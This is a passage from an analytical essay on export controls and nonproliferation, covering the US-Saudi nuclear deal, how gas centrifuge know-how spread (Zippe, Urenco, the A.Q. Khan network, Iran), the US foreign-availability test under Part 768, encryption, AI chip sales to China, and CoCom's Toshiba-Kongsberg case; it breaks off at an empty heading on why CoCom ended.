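| Enrichment | Given up | Possible, after a two-year study of whether it would pay |

The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to as much as 20 per cent, possibly with American technology. The United States might build and run the enrichment plant to keep Saudi Arabia from acquiring the technology. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that, if a study finds against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another country after ten years. That restriction would cover only a third of the agreement's term. Crown Prince Mohammed bin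 Salman has said that Saudi Arabia would build a nuclear weapon if Iran did.

The administration argues that the United States is better off taking part in the Saudi nuclear programme than being shut out of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the deal gives American companies a central role and largely excludes foreign ones. If so, Washington would have continuing leverage over the programme that it would lack if Russia or China built it. But in a November 2026 brief urging senators to reject the deal, the Arms Control Association cites reports of a side letter that lets the Saudis use foreign companies offering better terms. The side letters are secret, but if those reports are accurate, the United States has relaxed its conditions without securing the sales that would give it influence later.

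Competition may not be the only reason for the weaker terms, since the US government may also have wanted the promise less. Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, note that the administration has used the threat of force to oppose enrichment in Iran while apparently tolerating it elsewhere to promote exports. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) stresses jobs and a "multi-billion-dollar partnership". Wanting the contract this much weakens a seller's bargaining position, regardless of the competition.

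The day after his energy secretary signed the deal, President Trump said it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The text sent to Congress in August contains no such condition, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), though White House officials insist the condition still stands. On December 1, 2026, the sponsors of a resolution to block the agreement expected a Senate vote within days, but Zengerle's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) described the resolution as unlikely to pass both chambers. AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month.

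## How gas centrifuge know-how spread from open research to secret programmes

The suppliers' bargain over reactors and fuel depended on enrichment staying beyond most countries' reach. In the 1950s, few states could afford the large plants needed for gaseous diffusion, the usual method. According to R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), an early diffusion plant used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s, he said, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria and enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year.

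A gas centrifuge separates the two forms of uranium by spinning them as a gas. In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) explain why centrifuges disrupted the existing controls. A centrifuge plant uses little power and looks much like any other factory, so a secret one is hard to find. A declared plant is also a problem, because one that fuels a single power reactor could instead make uranium for dozens of bombs a year, and its owner could switch before other governments had time to react.

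Centrifuges also made it easier for countries to do without foreign fuel suppliers. Wood and colleagues calculate that even if a country's own enrichment cost three times the market price, its nuclear electricity would cost less than 10 per cent more. A country that can build centrifuges therefore has little reason to give up anything important for a promise of foreign fuel.

### From a Soviet camp to Virginia

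Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, did the first serious centrifuge work, separating isotopes of chlorine in 1934. In 1941 the US government set aside nearly four times as much money for his method as for gaseous diffusion. But his machines kept breaking down, and the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, dropped them in 1944.

The Soviet Union took up the problem with captured scientists. In 1946 Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, went from a detention camp to an institute on the Black Sea, where he worked under the German physicist Max Steenbeck. By the mid-1950s their group had a simple machine that ran reliably. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarises Kemp's history of the work, which found that the solutions were mostly engineering ideas from around 1900. The Manhattan Project could have used them. The Soviet group had worked independently,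 and its machine had no rare ingredient that a government could withhold.

The Soviet Union let Zippe go in 1956. At a conference the next year he realised how far ahead his old team was, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, and he patented the design. American intelligence had noticed him. The AEC brought him to Washington for a briefing in 1957, then hired him to repeat his Soviet work from memory at Beams's university from 1958 to 1960. The reports he wrote there, which the US government paid for, were unclassified and made the Soviet know-how public.

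West German and Dutch scientists were publishing their centrifuge research too. They wanted to make reactor fuel and eventually stop depending on American supplies, so they treated the work as ordinary commercial research.

The AEC asked one of its contractors, the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, to build centrifuges based on Zippe's results. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, a team of no more than fifteen people learned in fifteen months to make every component themselves and to run a group of machines together.

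### The attempt to make it secret again

The United States had already tried once to keep centrifuges from a particular buyer. In 1954 Brazil asked to buy three small ones from a firm in West Germany, which the Western allies still occupied, and the occupation authorities refused at US urging (Burr, 2015). They lost the power to refuse when the occupation ended, and Brazil had its machines within a few years. The centrifuges were too weak for military use, and in 1960 the AEC's director of classification assured Congress that the Brazilians did not know how to make more.

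In February 1960 Union Carbide reported that building a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult", even for a country with little industry, and AEC staff thought that about twenty countries could do it. This worried officials, and Secretary of State Christian Herter and AEC chairman John McCone decided that centrifuge research should become secret.

American secrecy alone would have achieved little, because West Germany's programme, which the AEC considered the most complete in the world, was open. If it stayed open, an American rule would mainly hold back researchers in the United States. German officials had reasons to hesitate to classify it. They had promised not to make nuclear weapons, and secret nuclear research would look like a breach of that promise. German law also barred them from classifying the work if the British or Dutch left theirs unclassified. Arthur Hartman,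 a State Department official, expected German companies to suspect a scheme to protect America's fuel monopoly, and warned that they might tell both governments to "go to hell".

An American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960 and found the Germans and Dutch willing to classify their centrifuge research, as Britain had already done. West Germany announced its decision in October, and the Dutch followed early in 1961. The four governments put nothing binding in writing, and officials later called the arrangement a "gentlemen's agreement". As with CoCom, each government's restrictions were useful only if the others kept theirs.

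The negotiations were meant to keep centrifuge research secret, but they drew public attention to it. Someone leaked news of them to a trade newsletter, and on October 11 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* both ran front-page stories about a cheaper way to make a nuclear bomb.

Secrecy could apply only to future work. British experts pointed out that a country could probably make weapons material, though inefficiently, from what scientists had already published. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, thought that unpublished practical know-how might be the crucial part. McCone told Congress that controlling the technology might be almost impossible, but that "it is worth trying". He also suggested flooding the market with cheap American reactor fuel to discourage others from entering the business. But in 1974 the AEC stopped taking firm orders.

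Wellerstein (2012), in *More on Centrifuge History*, reports research by the historian John Krige on the talks that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. British officials warned privately that a future bomb-maker might choose centrifuges. American officials thought secrecy and export controls would be enough, and did not want to reopen a text that had taken years to negotiate. The treaty's silence on enrichment, which Nephew and Bowen call a loophole, was therefore not an oversight. A secret AEC study from about 1967, however, acknowledged that a country might make significant progress using only unclassified information.

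### Urenco, Khan and Pakistan

Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company, grew partly out of a wish to escape the American monopoly on reactor fuel. The United States had briefly threatened to end all exchanges of nuclear information with Britain unless it could check that the British centrifuge design contained no American secrets, but it eventually accepted that there were none. The monopoly had given American allies a reason to develop centrifuges, and the know-how leaked from their programme.

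Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm contracted by Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974, the year India tested its nuclear device, he gained access to classified design documents. A veteran of the programme told Nuclear Engineering International that Khan saw so much because the Dutch were "in a hurry" to set up a German machine. Khan took copies of the designs to Pakistan in 1975.

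This was theft, but it was not enough by itself. Khan and his colleagues still needed foreign suppliers long after they had the drawings, and bought equipment, much of it dual-use, through a network of agents and European companies. According to Montgomery, the drawings were incomplete and partly wrong, and described a machine that Urenco had abandoned. They did not explain why the designers had made their choices. Pakistan had planned to build a simpler machine, but dropped it in favour of Khan's plans. Kemp estimates that the machine it built instead took six years to develop, compared with an average of two for simple machines that countries designed themselves.

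American pressure may have pushed Pakistan towards centrifuges. Pakistan had been pursuing both reprocessing and enrichment, and Nuclear Engineering International suggests that it concentrated on enrichment after Washington persuaded other countries not to help with reprocessing. The United States then did little to stop the enrichment programme. The National Security Archive calls the American effort half-hearted and says this was because Washington wanted Pakistan as a Cold War ally.

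### Khan's customers

Khan began using his purchasing network to sell centrifuge technology. Iran, which had started a centrifuge programme in 1985, received blueprints and parts from his suppliers in about 1987. Libya bought twenty assembled machines in 1997 and later ordered thousands more. North Korea obtained designs and a few machines, mostly in the late 1990s. Khan had stolen the know-how and never published it, so each customer had to buy it and go back to him for parts and advice.

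Iraq refused Khan's offer because it feared a trap, and in any case it had other sources. Engineers from a German firm that worked with Urenco supplied it with blueprints and advice in the late 1980s. This was a second leak from the same programme, more than a decade after the first. The Dutch had tightened their security after Khan, but Nuclear Engineering International notes that nobody applied the lesson in Germany.

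The network also exposed its customers, because they all needed similar parts and investigators who recognised the parts could trace the buyers. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya. In 2003 they followed a consignment from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and had it intercepted. Libya gave up its programme that December. When inspectors arrived in January, they found much of the equipment still in its boxes. Pakistan strengthened its export laws after Khan's exposure in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*.

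### Union Carbide's forecasts and what happened

In a 1960 report, Union Carbide estimated how long different kinds of countries would need to produce weapons material with centrifuges. The company revised its estimates in 1964, after its engineers had built their own centrifuges.

| Class of country | Examples | 1960 forecast | 1964 forecast, without knowledge of American work | 1964 forecast, with some knowledge of it |
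|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | About 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Y: limited industry | Brazil, Israel | About 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Z: little industry | Egypt, Pakistan (in the 1964 list) | About 8 years, with help from a class X country | Not possible | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

The last two columns give a rough estimate of how long secrecy would have delayed other countries. If the United States had kept all its results secret, it would have delayed an advanced country by three years and a middling one by two. Secrecy mattered most against the poorest countries, which could not have managed alone, but they needed foreign advisers and equipment as well as information.

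Pakistan came close to the forecast. It obtained Dutch and German designs and imported equipment, as the report had said a class Z country would have to. According to most accounts, it first produced weapons-grade uranium in the early 1980s, seven or eight years after Khan's return. Brazil's navy began centrifuge work in 1979, and the president announced in 1987 that the country could enrich uranium. Those eight years were within the range forecast for class Y, although Brazil was not making weapons material.

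Other countries took far longer. In April 2006, 21 years after starting its programme, Iran announced that it had enriched a tiny amount of uranium to a low level. Libya worked on centrifuges from the early 1980s until 2003 and, by its own account, never made one that worked, even with a European expert's help. Iraq began its programme in 1987, according to Wood and colleagues, and had tested a modified Urenco machine by January 1991, when the Gulf War stopped the work. It had planned to have a group of machines running in 1996, nine years after it began.

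The class X forecasts never had a proper test, because West Germany, Sweden and Japan did not try to build a bomb. For the rest, Union Carbide was about right on what the work required of a country that organised it well, but it had no way to predict which countries would organise it well.

### Kemp's study of national programmes

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, made the boldest case that controls on centrifuge technology no longer work. He examined the history of some twenty national programmes, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and read formerly secret American and British studies. He also assessed the skills and tools that a basic centrifuge requires.

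Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technological barrier "slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s". The basic centrifuge had not changed since the 1960s, while ordinary engineering had improved almost everywhere, so nearly any state could now build one without foreign help or controlled imports. Two counts support this. Jenkins, formerly Britain's ambassador to the IAEA, reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty countries had built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) cites Kemp's article for a different figure, fourteen countries that had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources".

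The counts are impressive, but they aren't enough to establish Kemp's claim about nearly all states. He studied countries that had set up programmes, which left out governments that thought the task beyond them, so the success rate in his sample is probably higher than a randomly chosen state could expect. The countries that succeeded alone also included Italy and Sweden, which had far more industry than most of the states he was generalising to. A country that has built a working centrifuge still has to build and run a plant before it has material for a bomb. His claim therefore rests mostly on his judgement of how easy the basic machine is to make. Union Carbide's fifteen-person team is good evidence for that judgement, though it had the support of a large company.

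Kemp does not want to abolish the controls, because he thinks they still keep the best centrifuges from spreading, obstruct other routes to a bomb, and hinder badly run programmes. But he argues that governments rely on them too much and pay too little attention to why a state might want nuclear weapons.

### Weak organisations, delays and restraint

Libya and Iraq are counterexamples. Both had money, foreign help and stolen designs, but neither got a bomb. Kemp treats Libya, and possibly Iraq, as exceptions in which the state could not manage a research programme. Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), thinks the problem is much more common, because rulers who treat the state as their own property interfere with their scientists and ruin the work. Iraq came fairly close to a bomb, and Libya did not. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer compares the two programmes in *Unclear Physics*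 (2016) and attributes much of the difference between them to the capacity of the state.

This qualification matters because the governments that most want a bomb are often the least able to organise the work. Montgomery cites research finding that non-military personal dictatorships pursue nuclear weapons more often than other states but succeed less often. But bad management slows a programme without reliably stopping it. Montgomery also describes Pakistan's programme as badly governed, with rival teams and almost no oversight of Khan, yet Pakistan succeeded. So did North Korea, although its first test, in 2006, used plutonium.

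Delay can be enough, however. Lisa Langdon Koch argues in *Frustration and Delay* (2019) that export controls work mainly by slowing a programme down. A delayed programme may still be unfinished when the politics around it change. Iraq's was unfinished when the Gulf War began, as was Libya's when Muammar Qaddafi decided he preferred better relations with the West. Kemp could accept this, since he agrees that controls make states spend longer fixing problems. He and Koch differ mostly on whether delay is worth much if nobody addresses the state's motive in the meantime.

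Montgomery goes further and calls the spread of centrifuges, on balance, a success for nonproliferation, because Khan's customers bought a difficult machine that they did not understand and the purchases alerted foreign intelligence. This is convincing for Libya, but less so for Iran, which eventually overcame the difficulties, and for North Korea, which chose a better design and was probably making its own parts by 2009. Montgomery's argument also relies on Kemp's finding that countries did better when they developed something simple at home. If so, Khan's customers were slow partly because they chose to buy, and a later government could develop a simple design itself instead.

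Montgomery and Kemp largely agree on why so few states have the bomb. Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany all looked into nuclear weapons but went no further, mainly, Montgomery argues, because they lacked strong reasons to continue. Kemp adds that most states value their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States more than a bomb. Those ties give suppliers a kind of leverage, but it comes from trade and protection and would survive even if everyone knew how to enrich uranium.

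### Iran before and after the bombing

Iran suspended enrichment in November 2003. While its centrifuge programme was still small, Britain, France and Germany tried to make the suspension permanent with a package that included reactor technology and guaranteed fuel. The talks failed, and Iran was enriching again by early 2006. Foreign fuel was worth little to a government close to making its own, and the programme had become a source of national pride. Wood and colleagues think foreign efforts to stop it added to its prestige.

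The 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme depended on lifting sanctions. Iran cut its centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and accepted closer inspections. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later went well beyond its limits. By June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a twelve-day campaign. It destroyed or badly damaged all the known enrichment plants except one, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared that plant, at Isfahan, on June 12. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, and they have never seen the plant. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that the attackers also struck.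 The IAEA told its members in November 2026 that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

Iran's nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on February 28, 2026 (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In June Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026). By September he was telling his board that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's programme for more than a year (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA's Grossi*). The estimate of 440.9 kilograms of uranium still dated from the day the bombing started, and *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agency could not establish how much remained or where it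 was. On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the inspectors (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026).

The bombing destroyed machines and buildings that Iran had taken decades to acquire. But Iran no longer has to buy drawings and parts from Khan's suppliers, as it did in 1987, because its engineers have since designed and made centrifuges and run thousands of them. Israel killed a number of nuclear scientists in the 2025 campaign, presumably to destroy some of that experience too, but a programme of this size had trained many others. Rebuilding would therefore take less time than the original work did, though the threat of further attacks may discourage it.

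Iraq and Libya also lost their equipment but kept some of what they had learned, and neither rebuilt. Inspectors destroyed Iraq's centrifuge programme after the 1991 war and kept watch for years, and Libya handed its equipment over. Foreign governments could see what remained and had a fair chance of noticing a new start. Although they have destroyed more in Iran, they can see less of what remains there, so they do not know how long the bombing delayed the programme or whether Iran has already begun to rebuild.

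## Foreign availability as a legal test for lifting controls

Kemp wanted governments to keep their controls on centrifuge technology, although he thought nearly any state could build a basic machine. Since 1977, American law has favoured lifting controls on many dual-use items if buyers can get an equivalent from another country, a condition called foreign availability. The government is then supposed to stop requiring a licence unless the president objects. This rarely happened in the early years. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988) found that by July 1987 the Commerce Department had begun 35 formal assessments of foreign availability and finished nine, two of which led it to lift a control.

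### From a recommendation to a duty

The Export Control Act of 1949 let officials restrict an item no matter how many other countries sold it. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), Congress first recommended in the Export Administration Act of 1969 that officials consider foreign supply. They could still ignore the recommendation.

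Congress went further in the *Export Administration Amendments of 1977*. If the president determined that comparable goods were available abroad without restriction and in significant quantities, he could no longer control them for national security reasons unless he had adequate evidence that lifting the control would do harm. If he kept the control, he had to start negotiations with the other supplying governments to end the foreign availability. But a president who never looked into foreign supply would not have to make the determination. The *Export Administration Act of 1979* therefore told the Commerce Secretary to review foreign supply "on a continuing basis". It also required a president who kept a national security control despite foreign availability to have the reasons and an estimate of the economic cost published.

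In 1985 Congress tried to make Commerce use these powers. It turned the department's foreign availability division into a full office and gave it 90 days to answer claims from technical advisory committees, which advise the government on export controls. It also made claims easier to prove. *The Proposed Export Facilitation Act of 1990*, a 1991 law review article, explains that exporters had previously needed "reliable" evidence. From 1985 Commerce had to accept "reasonable" evidence unless reliable evidence contradicted it, and in 1988 Congress shifted the whole burden of proof to the department.

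### What a claimant has to show

The rules are now in Part 768 of the export regulations. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* lists four criteria, and a claim must meet all of them.

| Criterion | Meaning | Examples of useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from a third country | Sales receipts, shipping documents, a display at a trade fair |
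| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | A list of components and where they come from |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough to make the US control ineffective | Production figures, stocks, spare factory capacity |
| Comparable quality | The item meets the description on the US control list and is similar in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life | A sample, manuals, an independent laboratory's comparison |

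An item ordinarily does not count as available if a country can get it only under a licence from a government that cooperates with American controls. For "controlled countries", which include China and Russia, a "sufficient quantity" means enough to meet the country's military needs.

An exporter first sends BIS a claim with evidence. If BIS accepts the evidence, it announces an assessment in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and asks the Defense and State departments and the intelligence agencies what they know. From the day BIS accepts the evidence, the Commerce Secretary has four months to decide and five to publish the result. These deadlines do not limit how long the process may take an exporter before then. If the Secretary finds foreign availability, Commerce must remove the licence requirement, including for less capable versions of the item. A company that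 has just been refused a licence can also file a claim to get that one sale approved.

The president can override the finding for six months if lifting the control would harm national security. During that time, the government must negotiate with the countries that supply the item. If the talks are progressing, the president can extend the override by up to twelve months. BIS must then lift the control unless the talks have ended the foreign supply. A control could therefore last almost two years after BIS accepted a valid claim against it, even if officials met every deadline.

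### Thirty-five assessments, two decontrols

By July 1987 Commerce had decontrolled two items, automatic saws for cutting semiconductor wafers and a type of infrared detector. In three other cases, including one on floppy disks, it concluded that its rules did not require a licence. In the remaining four, which included hard disk drives and aerial film, it found no foreign availability. Commerce objected that GAO had counted only cases announced in the Federal Register, and said it had completed 67 assessments by October 1987. But only 24 concerned lifting controls. Most of the others were internal studies, for example to prepare for CoCom's reviews of its control list.

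The nine cases took 16 months on average, ranging from 6 to 28, whereas Congress had envisaged 90 days. Commerce pointed out that the law set this deadline only for claims from advisory committees, but its own regulations had adopted the same standard for exporters' claims. The average may understate the delay because it excludes cases still open, one of which was already 47 months old.

Gathering evidence and drafting an assessment took a median of seven months. Commerce then had to consult the Defense Department, though the law did not require Defense's consent. Defense often disputed positive findings, which held that an item was available abroad, but had never opposed a negative one. Two of three negative findings came out within a month of Defense's reply, while all three positive ones took at least four months. Ten more draft positive findings were still waiting after Defense had replied,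 one of them for more than three years. Commerce denied that it was reluctant to overrule Defense, but this pattern makes the denial hard to believe.

Defense asked the president to override Commerce in four cases. He refused in three, and in June 1987 his national security adviser told Commerce to begin lifting the controls. One case concerned wire bonders, which attach tiny wires to computer chips, and another concerned jig grinders, which are precision machine tools. The departments kept arguing about whether the items were available abroad, so Commerce did not publish its finding on wire bonders until September or on jig grinders until December. Lifting a control on sales to the Soviet bloc also required negotiations in CoCom, which took another eight months for the wafer saws.

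Companies saw little point in filing claims. They accounted for only ten of the 35 cases, and seven of those began after March 1987, when Commerce finished decontrolling the wafer saws. Company officials told GAO that industry would not use the programme much unless it produced results.

### Later cases and the 2018 Act

By 2010 the Office of Foreign Availability no longer existed, and another Commerce office had taken over its work. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* reports that in May 2009 BIS lifted some licence requirements on thermal cameras, such as those firefighters use, for exports to 36 allied countries. An industry source said it had taken three years to get BIS interested and another three for BIS to reach agreement with Defense.

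BIS's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance* refers exporters to a 2014–2015 assessment of plasma etching machines, which carve circuits into silicon wafers. Commerce found that a Chinese company was already making comparable machines.

Part 768 shows signs of neglect. In June 2026 it still gave CoCom, which closed in 1994, up to four months to review a decontrol. Its list of controlled countries still included Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004.

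Congress repealed the 1979 Act in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The new law, in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), still requires a process for assessing whether comparable foreign items make a control ineffective, "including a mechanism to address that disparity", but does not require that mechanism to lift the control. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, note that the old regulations stayed in force, but that the government can, without going back to Congress, change those based on provisions the new law dropped. The duty to lift a control therefore seems to rest on Part 768 alone. BIS's web page *Foreign Availability Assessments* still cites the repealed Act as the authority for the programme.

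### Where the test breaks down

A foreign product's manufacturer and its Soviet buyer knew the most about its sales, but neither was likely to help Commerce. The department's analysts therefore relied on brochures, trade magazines, visits to factories and trade fairs, and intelligence reports. If they had no clear evidence that a product contained controlled American parts, they assumed that it did not. GAO examined Defense's evidence in two disputed cases and found it generally inconclusive, because it came mainly from the department's own engineers and consultants. The two departments also failed to share their evidence. Commerce refused to photocopy entire case files for Defense, which said it lacked the staff to read them at Commerce's offices.

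The word "comparable" causes a different problem. Under the 1979 Act, foreign goods had to be of "sufficient" quality to make the licence requirement ineffective, and Congress changed this to "comparable" in 1985. *The Proposed Export Facilitation Act of 1990* argues that the change helped exporters, since officials could no longer simply declare a foreign product inadequate. This is only partly right, because the old wording let an exporter argue that a much worse product was still good enough for the Soviet army. Now the foreign product has to resemble the American one, even if the buyer could manage with less, so a substitute can fail the test despite destroying most of a supplier's leverage.

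None of the four criteria covers price, so a foreign machine can count as comparable even if it costs three times as much as the American one. An assessment can therefore find a control ineffective even though it makes buyers pay much more.

The test also does not protect exporters from a competitor that is about to enter the market, because a claimant has to show what the buyer can get now. By the time the competitor's product is on sale and officials have assessed it, American companies may already have lost customers, as they did to Brokat in online banking. The 1994 policy on satellites avoided this by considering what foreign companies would soon be able to do. The 2018 Act does something similar for "emerging and foundational technologies", a separate category of new controls. Officials must consider how these technologies are developing abroad and how controls might affect their development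 in the United States. If an international control group has not adopted a control within three years of the United States proposing it, officials may reconsider whether to keep it.

### How Clinton exempted encryption

President Clinton's Executive Order 13026 of November 15, 1996 moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list but suspended the foreign availability rules that would normally have applied to it there. His stated reason, reproduced in the U.S. Code, was that officials could not discuss the foreign availability of encryption in public or in court without revealing classified information.

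This was plausible, because to show that a foreign program was not comparable, the NSA might have had to explain how it could break that program. But the exemption also protected the government's bargaining position. Six weeks earlier, Vice President Gore had offered to let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery. A company that could get the same permission by pointing to a foreign product would have had little reason to make that promise.

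Unlike an ordinary override, the order covered a whole class of products before Commerce had assessed any of them, and it did not expire after 18 months. Although the government relaxed most of its encryption controls in 2000, the exemption was still in Part 768 in June 2026.

### Reasons to keep a control anyway

A control can be worth keeping after substitutes appear if it delays the buyer. In 1990 the government refused to let U S West build a fibre-optic line across the Soviet Union, because the Defense Department feared that intelligence agencies would find it harder to intercept Soviet communications. Even if a foreign company had built the line a few years later, the agencies could have gone on listening in the meantime. Koch's argument about centrifuges is similar. Delay is worth less if the government has no use for the extra time. A procedure that takes 16 months to examine a control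 will cause some delay even if nobody has decided that the delay is useful.

A control can also raise the buyer's costs. Without American competition, foreign sellers can charge more, and the buyer may have to accept worse service or rewrite software. Under the U.S. Code (1994), the president was supposed to try diplomatic alternatives to foreign policy controls if foreign supplies would leave a country with "little or no economic costs". The cost argument for controls is strongest when the substitute is expensive or poor, and weakens as the substitute improves. Exporters also lose sales, while their competitors gain revenue to spend on better products.

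Governments sometimes keep controls to express disapproval, even when the buyer can get the goods elsewhere. But this can anger allies that also supply the goods, making it harder to persuade them to stop selling. In the early 1980s the United States barred American-owned companies abroad from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and European governments objected strongly to Washington applying its law in their countries.

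### AI chips for China

Many of these arguments have returned in the debate over selling AI chips to China. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia, the leading maker, that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with earlier controls. The next month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years, and that the controls had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Huang had a commercial interest in loosening the controls, but so did the encryption companies, and some of their warnings about foreign competitors were correct.

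Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered with an estimate of quantity, telling Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In July the government nevertheless agreed to allow H20 sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He was arguing that selling now might keep a Chinese substitute from winning customers later, but Part 768 does not cover future supply.

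In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS began considering licences for it case by case instead of presuming refusal. Bloomberg reported that officials had been influenced by a Huawei system that joined 384 chips and performed about as well as an Nvidia system with 72. They also expected Huawei to make a few million chips in 2026, many times Kessler's estimate for the year before. Huawei's system may do similar work to Nvidia's, but it needs more than five times as many chips and uses far more electricity, so whether Huawei's product is comparable depends on the measure used.

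Nvidia could not have settled the matter by filing a claim under Part 768, which covers only items controlled for national security purposes. The control list gives "regional stability" as the reason for controlling advanced AI chips, and the Congressional Research Service classes this as a foreign policy reason. If the procedure had applied, its definition of quantity would have favoured Nvidia, because it counts only military needs for a controlled country. Two hundred thousand chips a year would be far too few for China's AI companies but might well be enough for its armed forces.

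## Computer export limits and the end of CoCom

During the Cold War the United States tried to prevent foreign availability by persuading other suppliers to refuse the same sales, mainly through CoCom, the allied committee on exports to communist countries. CoCom closed on March 31, 1994. Over the next eight years the United States raised its main limit on the speed of exported computers from 1,500 million operations a second to 190,000 million.

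### How CoCom worked

According to the Select Committee of the United States House of Representatives' *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*, 15 countries created CoCom in 1949 by informal agreement, without a treaty, and two more joined later. By the end it included every NATO member except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members agreed on three lists, covering nuclear items, weapons and dual-use industrial goods, and reviewed each at least every three or four years. A government that wanted to allow a sale of certain listed items had to ask the others for an exception, which any of them could veto. Each government licensed its own exporters and punished violations under its own laws.

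The veto mattered because a buyer needs only one willing seller. Suppose all seventeen members could make a certain machine, and each, deciding alone, had a 5 per cent chance of allowing a particular sale. The chance that at least one would allow it is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58 per cent. Requiring all seventeen to agree reduces this almost to zero, provided each government stops its own companies from making unapproved sales.

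*The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) describes a law of the early 1950s that threatened to end American economic aid to any country that would not cooperate with export controls. This leverage weakened as Europe recovered and aid became less important. The allies never accepted the whole American control list, and the United States controlled many items alone, especially those on which it had a near monopoly. CoCom's members could still act together in a crisis, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 they agreed to stop proposing exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union.

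### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach began in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four large milling machines that could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. CoCom's rules barred the sale, so the exporters described the machines in their paperwork as a simpler model. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where they could shape ship propellers very precisely. More precise propellers are quieter, which makes submarines harder to find.

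An employee of the Japanese trading company that had helped arrange the deal wrote to CoCom about it in December 1985. Toshiba Machine denied the allegation, and the Japanese government at first accepted the denial. CoCom had no investigators or courts of its own. The case progressed only when American officials pressed Japan and Norway, whose police confirmed the sales in 1987.

Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and lengthened the maximum prison sentence for such offences. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. In 1988 Congress banned most imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and barred both parent companies from US government contracts for the same period. Losing access to the American market was a much stronger threat than any CoCom could make.

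The damage is harder to establish. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, but the submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived. Norwegian police also found that companies in other CoCom countries had sold controlled machine tools to the Soviet Union. The case is therefore clearer evidence of weak enforcement than of what the Soviet navy gained. If the trading company's employee had kept quiet, the other governments might never have learned of the sale.

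### Why CoCom ended

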